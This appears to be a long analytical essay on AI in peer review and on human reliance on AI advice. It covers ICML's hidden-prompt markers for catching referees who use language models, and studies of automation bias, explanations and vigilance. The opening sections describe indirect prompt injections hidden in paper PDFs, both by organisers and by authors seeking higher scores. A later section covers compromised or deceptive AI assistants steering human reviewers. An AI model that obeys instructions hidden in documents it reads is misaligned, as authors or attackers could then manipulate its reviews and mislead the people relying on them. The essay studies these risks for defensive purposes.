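Researchers disagreed about AI in peer review, so ICML adopted two policies. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let referees use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Every referee under Policy A had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

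The organisers added a marker to the PDF of every submitted paper, instructing any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. A person would not normally see the marker. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. A review that contained both phrases was therefore strong evidence that the referee had given the paper to a language model. A person then checked every flagged review, in case the referee had noticed the marker and mentioned it. The chairs put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001.

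The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 referees, all under Policy A. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 referees who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 referees, 398 were *reciprocal reviewers*, who referee other papers on behalf of one they have submitted. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2 per cent of all submissions. The chairs acknowledge that deleting reviews disrupted the process, since some papers needed new referees.

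All 506 had agreed not to use a language model. A conference that relies on such promises may therefore believe that only people judged a paper when an AI read it and drafted the review, and nobody would then think to ask whether the author had manipulated the AI. The flagged reviews were about 1 per cent of all ICML reviews. That total includes reviews under Policy B, so the share among Policy A reviews was higher.

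The count is also a lower bound, because the marker mostly catches referees who upload the PDF and paste the model's answer into the form. It can miss those who rewrite the answer or remove the marker, and referees could have known about the method for almost the whole review period. The models also did not always follow the marker, though most did so more than 80 per cent of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline. If the rate in practice was 80 per cent, the 795 detected reviews would imply about 990 by equally careless referees.

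The chairs conclude from a flagged review only that the referee used a model at some point. They make no claim about the quality of the review, and the flag does not prove that the AI decided the verdict.

This evidence is still firmer than the output of software that judges from a text's style whether an AI wrote it. ICML did not use such software, whose results can depend heavily on its settings. Wang and colleagues cite an audit of 969 position papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference. A detector gave 28.2 per cent of them its maximum AI score when it assessed whole documents, but the high-confidence share fell to 12.7 per cent when it assessed 100 words at a time.

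ICML's marker is an indirect prompt injection, like the instructions that authors hid in 2025. GPT-5.4 rarely raised a score when instructed to, but most of the models that ICML tested inserted the two odd phrases that the marker requested, perhaps because the request looks harmless. If developers train models to ignore every instruction in a document, these injections will no longer help dishonest authors influence reviews or organisers detect AI use.

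### Objections from referees

NeurIPS, which bans referees from uploading papers to chatbots, also hid markers in its papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some referees objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argues that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust peer review depends on.

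Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made a marker visible in one of them. He took it for an attempt by the authors to manipulate the review and rejected the paper. He changed his mind only after he found a marker in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing the matter online. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same text in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own. She calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and thinks that people blame referees too much for the wider problems of peer review.

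The NeurIPS organisers reply that they tell any referee who notices a marker not to penalise the paper, and that they cannot discuss details because doing so would make the method less effective. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, says hidden markers are feasible and reports "overwhelming support" from researchers who are tired of colleagues pasting in AI-written reviews.

The organisers' reply only partly answers Auer's practical complaint, because a referee who quietly marks a paper down may never contact them. A public warning would protect innocent authors, but it would also alert the referees whom the marker is meant to catch. The strength of the evidence also depends on the phrase. A person could easily write "The claims of the paper", one of the NeurIPS phrases that The Transmitter quotes, so on its own it would be much weaker evidence than one of ICML's random pairs.

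### How AI input changes human reviews

A manipulated AI review affects a paper's outcome only if it changes what people decide. Two large conference trials show how referees respond to AI input in ordinary conditions.

At ICLR 2025, the organisers ran a randomised experiment in which an AI gave referees optional feedback on their reviews. It covered about 20,000 reviews, and 27 per cent of the referees who received feedback updated their reviews. According to a summary by Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, the updated reviews were 80 words longer, and evaluators found them more informative. Referees also participated more in the later discussion with authors.

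The random assignment makes this good evidence that AI feedback changes what referees write. It is weaker evidence that feedback changes their verdicts, because the referees had already written a review when the feedback arrived, and a longer, clearer review can still reach the same conclusion.

The AAAI-26 pilot went further by having AI write whole reviews. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, where the AI reviews led by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. However, respondents also thought the AI reviews were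 more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasise minor issues.

Committee members agreed in 46.6 per cent of their responses that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and in 49.4 per cent that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8 per cent reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6 per cent disagreed.

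That 13.8 per cent of responses is a poor measure of influence. People do not always notice what has affected their judgement, and the survey was voluntary. Every paper in full review also had an AI review, so there was no comparison group without one.

Russo Latona and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, estimated that at least 15.8 per cent of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Among otherwise similar papers, those with an AI-assisted review were accepted at a rate 3.1 percentage points higher, and for borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points. The researchers had to infer which referees had used AI, and papers that attract such referees may differ in other ways. Still, the larger difference for borderline papers is what one would expect if AI-assisted reviews sometimes change the outcome of close decisions, where a small artificial gain would also help an author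 most.

Neither the ICLR experiment nor the AAAI pilot tested how human referees decide when somebody has manipulated the AI's input. Baumann and colleagues describe a NeurIPS 2026 trial that randomly assigns referees to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group produced them. The trial can measure the effect of AI help, but none of the three groups receives manipulated help.

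A direct test would use papers with known flaws. Researchers would give some referees an honest AI review and others a review that the author had manipulated, then compare how many in each group found the flaw and recommended rejection. A referee who reads the whole paper might notice that the AI has praised a weak experiment, but one who is short of time might repeat the praise. Organisers can't learn from either trial how often that would happen.

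## Why people follow an assistant that is wrong

For decades, researchers have run similar tests in settings other than peer review. They give people wrong advice, usually with evidence that would show it is wrong, and count how many follow the advice.

### Cockpits and mammograms

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Students flew a simulated aircraft, steering while they watched a panel of gauges. Half of them also had a computer that monitored the gauges and alerted them when they needed to act. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

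The computer failed to flag a few events that needed a response, although the correct readings were on the screen. Students without the computer failed to respond to 3 per cent of these events (omission errors), and students with it failed to respond to 41 per cent. The computer also recommended some actions that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed this advice about 65 per cent of the time (commission errors). The unaided students received no advice, so they have no commission-error rate to compare.

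Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found a similar effect in trained mammogram readers who used software that marks suspicious areas. Twenty readers saw the software's output for 60 cases, and nineteen others examined the same cases without it. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately included many that the software had handled badly. When the software had left a cancer unmarked, readers who saw its output made the right decision 21 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the unaided readers. These cancers were difficult, since even the unaided readers missed more than half. Differences between the two groups of readers may also account for some of the gap.

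Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wrong advice shown on the screen. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct (%) | Suggestion wrong (%) |
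|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers gave the right rating only 45.5 per cent of the time. That group had only five people, so the figure is rough. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent combines the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice in unknown proportions.

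AI support can still improve mammography overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI in diagnosis, including the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments as weaker evidence, a "signal" that still needs confirmation. The results of the trial and the experiments are compatible, because an aid that is usually right can raise average performance while making people worse on the cases it gets wrong. An adversary cares only about cases the assistant gets wrong, so Dratsch's right-hand column is more informative here than MASAI's average.

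### Physicians and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an early randomised trial of wrong advice from a language model. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians saw sound recommendations for every case, while the researchers gave the others recommendations with errors inserted in three cases.

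The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with some wrong advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This difference is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

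Physicians in that trial never found out which diagnoses were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested what happens when physicians see the results of their decisions and those results contradict the AI. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians saw the outcome immediately after each decision.

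The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

By following the labels, physicians had made them look correct. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, simply because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got a drug that works. To find out that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated. The grant reviewer, who opens only flagged applications, gets similarly lopsided feedback.

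In the second experiment the drug was useless, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still treated 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, although the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues concede that someone who knows nothing about a disease may be right to defer to a classification system, but this justifies deferring on the first few patients better than on the sixtieth. A more serious limitation is that no group received the same labels from a human. In an earlier version of the experiment, members of the public behaved in much the same way when the labels did not come from an AI. The physicians may therefore have been willing to follow a classification from any source, not just an AI.

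### Effort, trust and anchoring

The simplest explanation is that following advice saves work. At 15 minutes each, the grant reviewer would need about 43 hours to read the 173 unflagged applications and find the two bad ones. A reviewer with a Friday deadline may reasonably skip them, and the two misses would then result from limited time rather than biased thinking. But if saved effort explained everything, people would correct errors that take almost no effort to check.

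Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers an error of that kind. Each teacher saw a student's work, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had.

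Teachers could work out the fair grade by counting correct answers, but their own grades still differed from it by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. Accepting the proposed grade would have left them 3 points off. When the proposed grade was harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points if the proposal was attributed to a colleague and 1.59 if it was attributed to an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds and regions, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the proposed grade was lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

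The lenient version is closer to a targeted item because its proposed grades are too high for bad work. The gap was also larger in this version, at 1.8 to 1.9 points, whichever label the teachers saw. Perhaps teachers dislike giving a 2. Even though checking was easy, the proposed grades still influenced teachers.

These experiments give less support than expected to the explanation that automation bias most readily suggests, which is that people follow a wrong assistant because they trust it too much. Goulas and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the harsh-grade effect to the AI's perceived ability. That is hard to accept as it stands, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, and they gave those ratings after grading. Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who thought the AI reliable, or who liked AI in general, to follow its labels more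 closely. Their first experiment found no such relationship, but it relied on self-reported attitudes, and its sample of 105 could have missed a modest effect. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had even been taught to evaluate AI output critically. An organisation that asks its reviewers how much they trust the assistant therefore learns little about whether they will catch a wrong verdict.

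*Anchoring* is the influence of a first figure or suggestion on later judgement. It would explain why a colleague's wrong grade also moved teachers away from the fair one. If anchoring matters, the order of events should matter too. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied that order in two studies. In one, 623 members of the public decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a photograph. Some participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their decision. Others saw the suggestion first and later reconsidered without it.

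The order made no difference to final accuracy overall, but it may have affected who followed the AI when it was wrong. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was also right. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, though not statistically significantly. Among physicians who also read a written explanation from a language model, the share rose by 19 percentage points.

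The physicians' figure is less impressive than it looks, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without AI. A physician with that chance of being right on each of two cases would get both wrong 78 per cent of the time, and would count as deferential without having deferred to the AI. The order effect is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it.

### When checking is harder than the task

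Checking an assistant's answer saves work only if it takes less effort than doing the task. The solution to an equation, for example, can be checked quickly by substituting it back. Checking is less likely to save work in grant review, where a proper check means reading the application anyway, and perhaps also working out why the assistant disagrees.

Sometimes a person can't do the task at all and can verify the assistant's answer only by judging an argument about something unfamiliar. Researchers study this situation in *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with answers from GPT-4. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always.

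In one of the experiments, participants read the model's long answers and researched them online. Some also received the model's guidance on how to check its claims. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This fits *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who starts from a plausible answer may search for its key terms, find pages that use them, and count that as confirmation. So 20 minutes of checking in a reviewer's log is weak evidence that the reviewer would have noticed an error.

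Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model beat both the model and unaided people. They suggest that participants may have done this partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. A team can do well that way even if no one can tell when the model is wrong. That strategy would not protect against a targeted item in a field the reviewer doesn't know.

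### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

Reviewing assistants rarely give a bare verdict. They also give reasons, partly in the hope that a bad reason will expose a bad verdict.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested the effect of an AI's written reasons in a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. In the study, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 health proposals should advance. Some screeners worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, either by itself or with a written rationale.

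Screeners with either form of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. The rationale made no further difference when the AI's reasons concerned objective criteria, which a screener could check. For subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts and community screeners behaved alike.

More encouragingly, mouse-tracking data showed that when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. They may have found mistakes by reading more closely, or they may have already disagreed and clicked around for support. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the extra agreement on subjective criteria was a mistake, because nobody knows the right verdict on a proposal's promise. The experiment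 does show that a rationale has the most influence on subjective criteria, where the reader has the least to check it against.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 320 online participants questions with known answers. They predicted from short profiles whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

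People followed the model significantly more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but they became no more accurate. A further analysis suggests that accuracy did not improve because explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with correct ones. Without explanations, participants followed correct predictions more readily than wrong ones. Plain, reasonable explanations were the most effective at winning agreement. Reliance seemed to taper off with the extremely persuasive texts, and participants who read those also took much longer to decide.

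The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues measured the gain and the loss in accuracy separately. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The table shows how each kind of AI help changed the public's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What the AI provided | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
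|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Highlighted areas of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They produced the largest average improvement, 7.7 points, because the AI was right on 10 of each participant's 12 images. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, a written explanation would beat a bare prediction on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. An organisation that measures average accuracy would therefore adopt the explanations. But on an item that an attacker targets, the attacker has made the assistant wrong, so only the 21.1-point loss applies.

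When the photograph was ambiguous, the explanations tended to cite real criteria, such as an irregular border. They rarely described features that were absent from the image. Participants could look at the mole themselves, but the explanations influenced what they saw in it.

The physicians in the study had such low unaided accuracy that wrong predictions could hardly reduce it, so their apparent resistance to those predictions, with or without explanations, is weak evidence that expertise protects people. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is somewhat better evidence, because the students deferred more. Written explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI. Even if the first diagnosis is no better, a physician who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague.

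Explanations can make experts more accurate too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy when the AI gave only its predictions and 82.7 per cent when it also explained them. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Together, these experiments suggest that an explanation helps people catch errors when they can compare it with something the assistant did not write, and know enough to do so. For example, people can check a summary that points to the page of a budget with the suspicious figure, whereas a fluent paragraph about a project's originality mostly makes them more likely to agree with the assistant.

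Sources can also mislead people who use them to check an explanation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether the passages supported that answer, and gave a final answer of their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

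In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with passages that seemed to support the AI may also have been more confusing.

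Switching was a reasonable choice for those physicians when no one was attacking the assistant, because the AI was right far more often when its citations supported it. In the 144 disagreements where exactly one side was right and a citation seemed to support the AI, the AI was right 121 times. But an attacker who influences which passages the assistant retrieves, or writes some of them, can make the citations seem to support a wrong answer. A person who checks the citations would then be relying on the part of the answer that the attacker had prepared.

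### When people ignore good advice

People also make errors by ignoring an assistant that is right. In the same experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians started with a wrong answer and saw a correct one from the AI in 171 decisions, and in 61 of those they did not adopt it. In 17 other decisions, they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Ignoring correct advice therefore accounted for more errors than following wrong advice, mainly because the AI was usually right.

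*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describes a trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that those with access scored 76 per cent, those without it 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone 92 per cent. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be due to chance. Some physicians probably dismissed good suggestions, and others may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

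Recchia and colleagues describe a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the human was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because experts are better at deciding when to overrule an assistant. As assistants improve, fewer reviewers will be better at the task than the assistant they review.

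People who agree with a wrong assistant may also not have been influenced by it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those (78 per cent). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been correct without it.

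That is a much smaller number, but it should be compared with the number of cases that the pathologist had diagnosed correctly without the AI. There were at most 39 of these, and in at least 31 per cent of them the pathologist changed to a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's advice. People and software both get hard cases wrong, so an experiment that does not record unaided judgements will count some of those shared mistakes as automation bias.

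An assistant may also influence physicians less in ordinary clinical work than in a test with one screen and one suggestion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the AI's text. But the comparison looked for systematic changes across many notes, so it would probably miss a few cases in which physicians followed a mistake.

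### Accidental errors, planted errors and adversaries

No outside attacker had compromised the assistant in any of these experiments. Researchers planted the wrong advice in the flight simulator, in Dratsch's mammogram ratings, and in the experiments by Qazi, Vinas, Goulas and their colleagues. In the other studies with known answers, the software made its own mistakes, although Alberdi, and Xu and colleagues, chose cases so that participants would see enough of those mistakes.

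A planted error resembles an attack in that somebody chose where to put it. But the researchers wanted to measure people's responses, so they did not keep revising the advice until reviewers accepted it, as an attacker who can test different versions has reason to do. An attacker can also choose a case that the reviewer is unlikely to know much about. The experiments also contained far more errors than a good assistant makes, with 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 in one and three out of six in another, and frequent errors may put people on their guard. The measured rates therefore don't apply directly to an attack, but most of these differences would help the attacker.

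The closest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI deliberately argues for a false answer. In a scalable-oversight design called *consultancy*, experimenters assign an AI one answer to argue for, and half the time that answer is wrong. Recchia and colleagues report that when Khan and colleagues used stronger AI models as consultants, judges agreed with the consultants more often and became less accurate. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

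An opposing argument can help in this situation. In their other experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 participants discuss difficult two-answer questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75 per cent of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. Someone worried about an attack might accept that trade-off. However, the opposing arguments came from the same model that gave the wrong answers, and a compromised assistant could write a weak argument for the correct answer.

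Judges in a consultancy experiment also know that the AI may be arguing for a falsehood. A grant reviewer with a compromised assistant has no such warning, and after months of sound recommendations may have reason not to expect a false one.

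## Detecting rare problems over long periods

The experiments on wrong advice packed many errors into a short session, but a grant reviewer may pass hundreds of sound applications before seeing a bad one. Two separate effects make people miss problems in those conditions. The vigilance decrement depends on how long a person has been monitoring. The prevalence effect comes from the rarity of the problems and can appear in the first few minutes. The two are easy to confuse because problems are usually rare when people monitor for long periods, and an organisation that confuses them may schedule more breaks for reviewers who are missing problems mainly because of their rarity.

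### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss more submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and more aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having Royal Air Force observers watch an unmarked clock face for two hours. Its single hand moved in equal steps but occasionally jumped twice the usual distance, and the observers had to report each double jump. Detection fell by 10 to 15 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

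Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion, or have lapses of attention in which they aren't really looking.

False alarms help to separate these explanations. Suppose a reviewer, like the grant assistant in the first section, starts with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and the hit rate later drops to 60 per cent. In the signal-detection model, each explanation predicts a different false-alarm rate.

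| Explanation for the lower hit rate | New false-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 24 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 3 |
| The reviewer passes a quarter of items without looking | 7.5 |

In most vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with hits, which is evidence against a simple loss of sensitivity. But lapses also reduce both rates, and the standard formulas don't account for them. For the last row, the formulas give a d′ of 1.69 and a criterion of 0.59, compared with 2.12 and 0.22 at the start, as if the reviewer had become both less sensitive and stricter. Sensitivity does seem to fall in some tasks, especially when signals arrive at about 24 a minute or more and the observer has to compare each one with something held in memory. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each application works at a much slower rate, four an hour.

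### Long sessions in real work

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, only four of which had looked for it in real work. One was the wartime radar report. Another, with 16 radar operators, found no decrement. A third found that airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes.

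Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then used records from a trial of breast screening in England, with more than a million women and 360 expert readers. They followed each reader through as many as 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of cancers that readers detected did not measurably change. Readers sped up from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent. This drop was mostly among women without cancer, so overall accuracy improved.

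In half of the trial, two readers went through the same batch of mammograms in opposite orders, and both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on. The change is therefore unlikely to be due to easier mammograms later in the batch. The readers chose when to rest, so the study provides little evidence about someone who has to keep going when tired.

The researchers think that readers became stricter during a session without becoming less sensitive. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women fits this explanation. Over the first 100 cases in a session, false recalls fell by 19 per cent, but detected cancers also fell, by 5 per cent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the English readers could become stricter without missing more cancers because they started out recalling women on slight evidence, whereas the same shift led the Norwegian readers to miss some.

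The half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from the early vigilance experiments is a poor guide to how long someone can usefully read grant applications. The double jump of Mackworth's clock hand was over in a moment, whereas in most document review, as in mammography, the material stays in view until the reader has finished with it. The limit may be a better guide for an engineer who watches an AI agent's log scroll past in real time.

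### The prevalence effect

The prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, persists even when people can search for as long as they need. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), untrained participants searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

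False alarms became less common as misses became more common, which suggests that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, regards this shift as important but not the whole explanation. People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Eye-tracking experiments show that they make fewer eye movements and more often fail to look at the target. Some misses occur because a person who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times presses it again by habit, but people still miss rare targets more often when they can correct their last answer.

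A stricter criterion is not necessarily a mistake. In the signal-detection model, a checker who wants to make as few errors as possible, and who counts both kinds equally, should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of bad items and ln is the natural logarithm. If half of the items are bad, c is 0. In the grant reviewer's batch 5 per cent are bad, so for a checker with the assistant's sensitivity the best criterion is ln 19 / 2.12 ≈ 1.39. That checker would flag about 4 of the 10 bad applications and 1 of the 190 good ones, and so make seven or eight errors. The assistant in the first section, which missed 2 bad applications and flagged 19 good ones, made 21.

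By this measure, the checker who misses six frauds out of ten does much better. But if a missed fraud is 19 times as bad as a needless flag, the best criterion goes back to 0, where the checker misses only 14 per cent of bad applications. The prevalence effect is harmful in screening because people seem to keep their habit of doubting that something very rare has just happened, which is usually sensible in everyday life.

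### Tests with professionals

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts at work show the same effect. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half with cancer, one at a time to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

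The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. False alarms were less common in the clinic, at 20 per cent compared with 27 per cent in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues explain that a cleaner comparison was impossible because radiologists would notice if half of their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory session with a realistic cancer rate would need thousands of normal mammograms. They doubt that motivation explains the result, because radiologists should care more about patients who seem real than about an experiment.

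The pooled error rates also suggest that both the criterion and d′ differed between the clinic and the laboratory. The estimated criterion is 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, a difference in the expected direction, but d′ is also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79. With only 50 cancers, the difference in d′ may be due to chance, but it would also be expected if radiologists searched less thoroughly during a normal working day.

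Wolfe reports similar prevalence effects in specialists who read cervical screening tests and in newly trained airport screeners. The airport finding is separate from a better-known undercover operation in which screeners missed more than 70 per cent of mock weapons and explosives. That operation doesn't show how many of the misses were due to rarity rather than, for example, good concealment.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) report in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* that the effect has also appeared in searches for letters, skin lesions and driving hazards. It has been hard to eliminate, although some forms of practice and feedback reduce it.

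### Adding an aid to a search for rare targets

The better an assistant works, the rarer bad items are among those it passes. In the grant reviewer's batch, 5 per cent of all applications are bad, compared with 30 per cent of the 27 flagged ones and about 1 per cent of the other 173. A reviewer who opens some of the 173 is therefore searching at about the lowest prevalence tested in the 2005 experiment.

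Kunar studied how people search for rare targets with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas of a medical image. In each of two experiments, 20 people without medical training learned to recognise a few cancers and then searched 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. Of every 1,000 images, 100 contained a cancer. The aid put a red box around the cancer in 60 of those, put the box in the wrong place in 20, and showed no box in the other 20. It also put a box on a quarter of the images without cancer.

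When the boxes appeared together with the image, participants in the second experiment missed 6 per cent of the correctly marked cancers and 29 per cent of cancers overall. These figures imply that they missed roughly 40 to 64 per cent of the other cancers, depending on how the overall rate averages the three kinds of image. Participants missed the most cancers when the aid marked nothing and somewhat fewer when it marked the wrong place.

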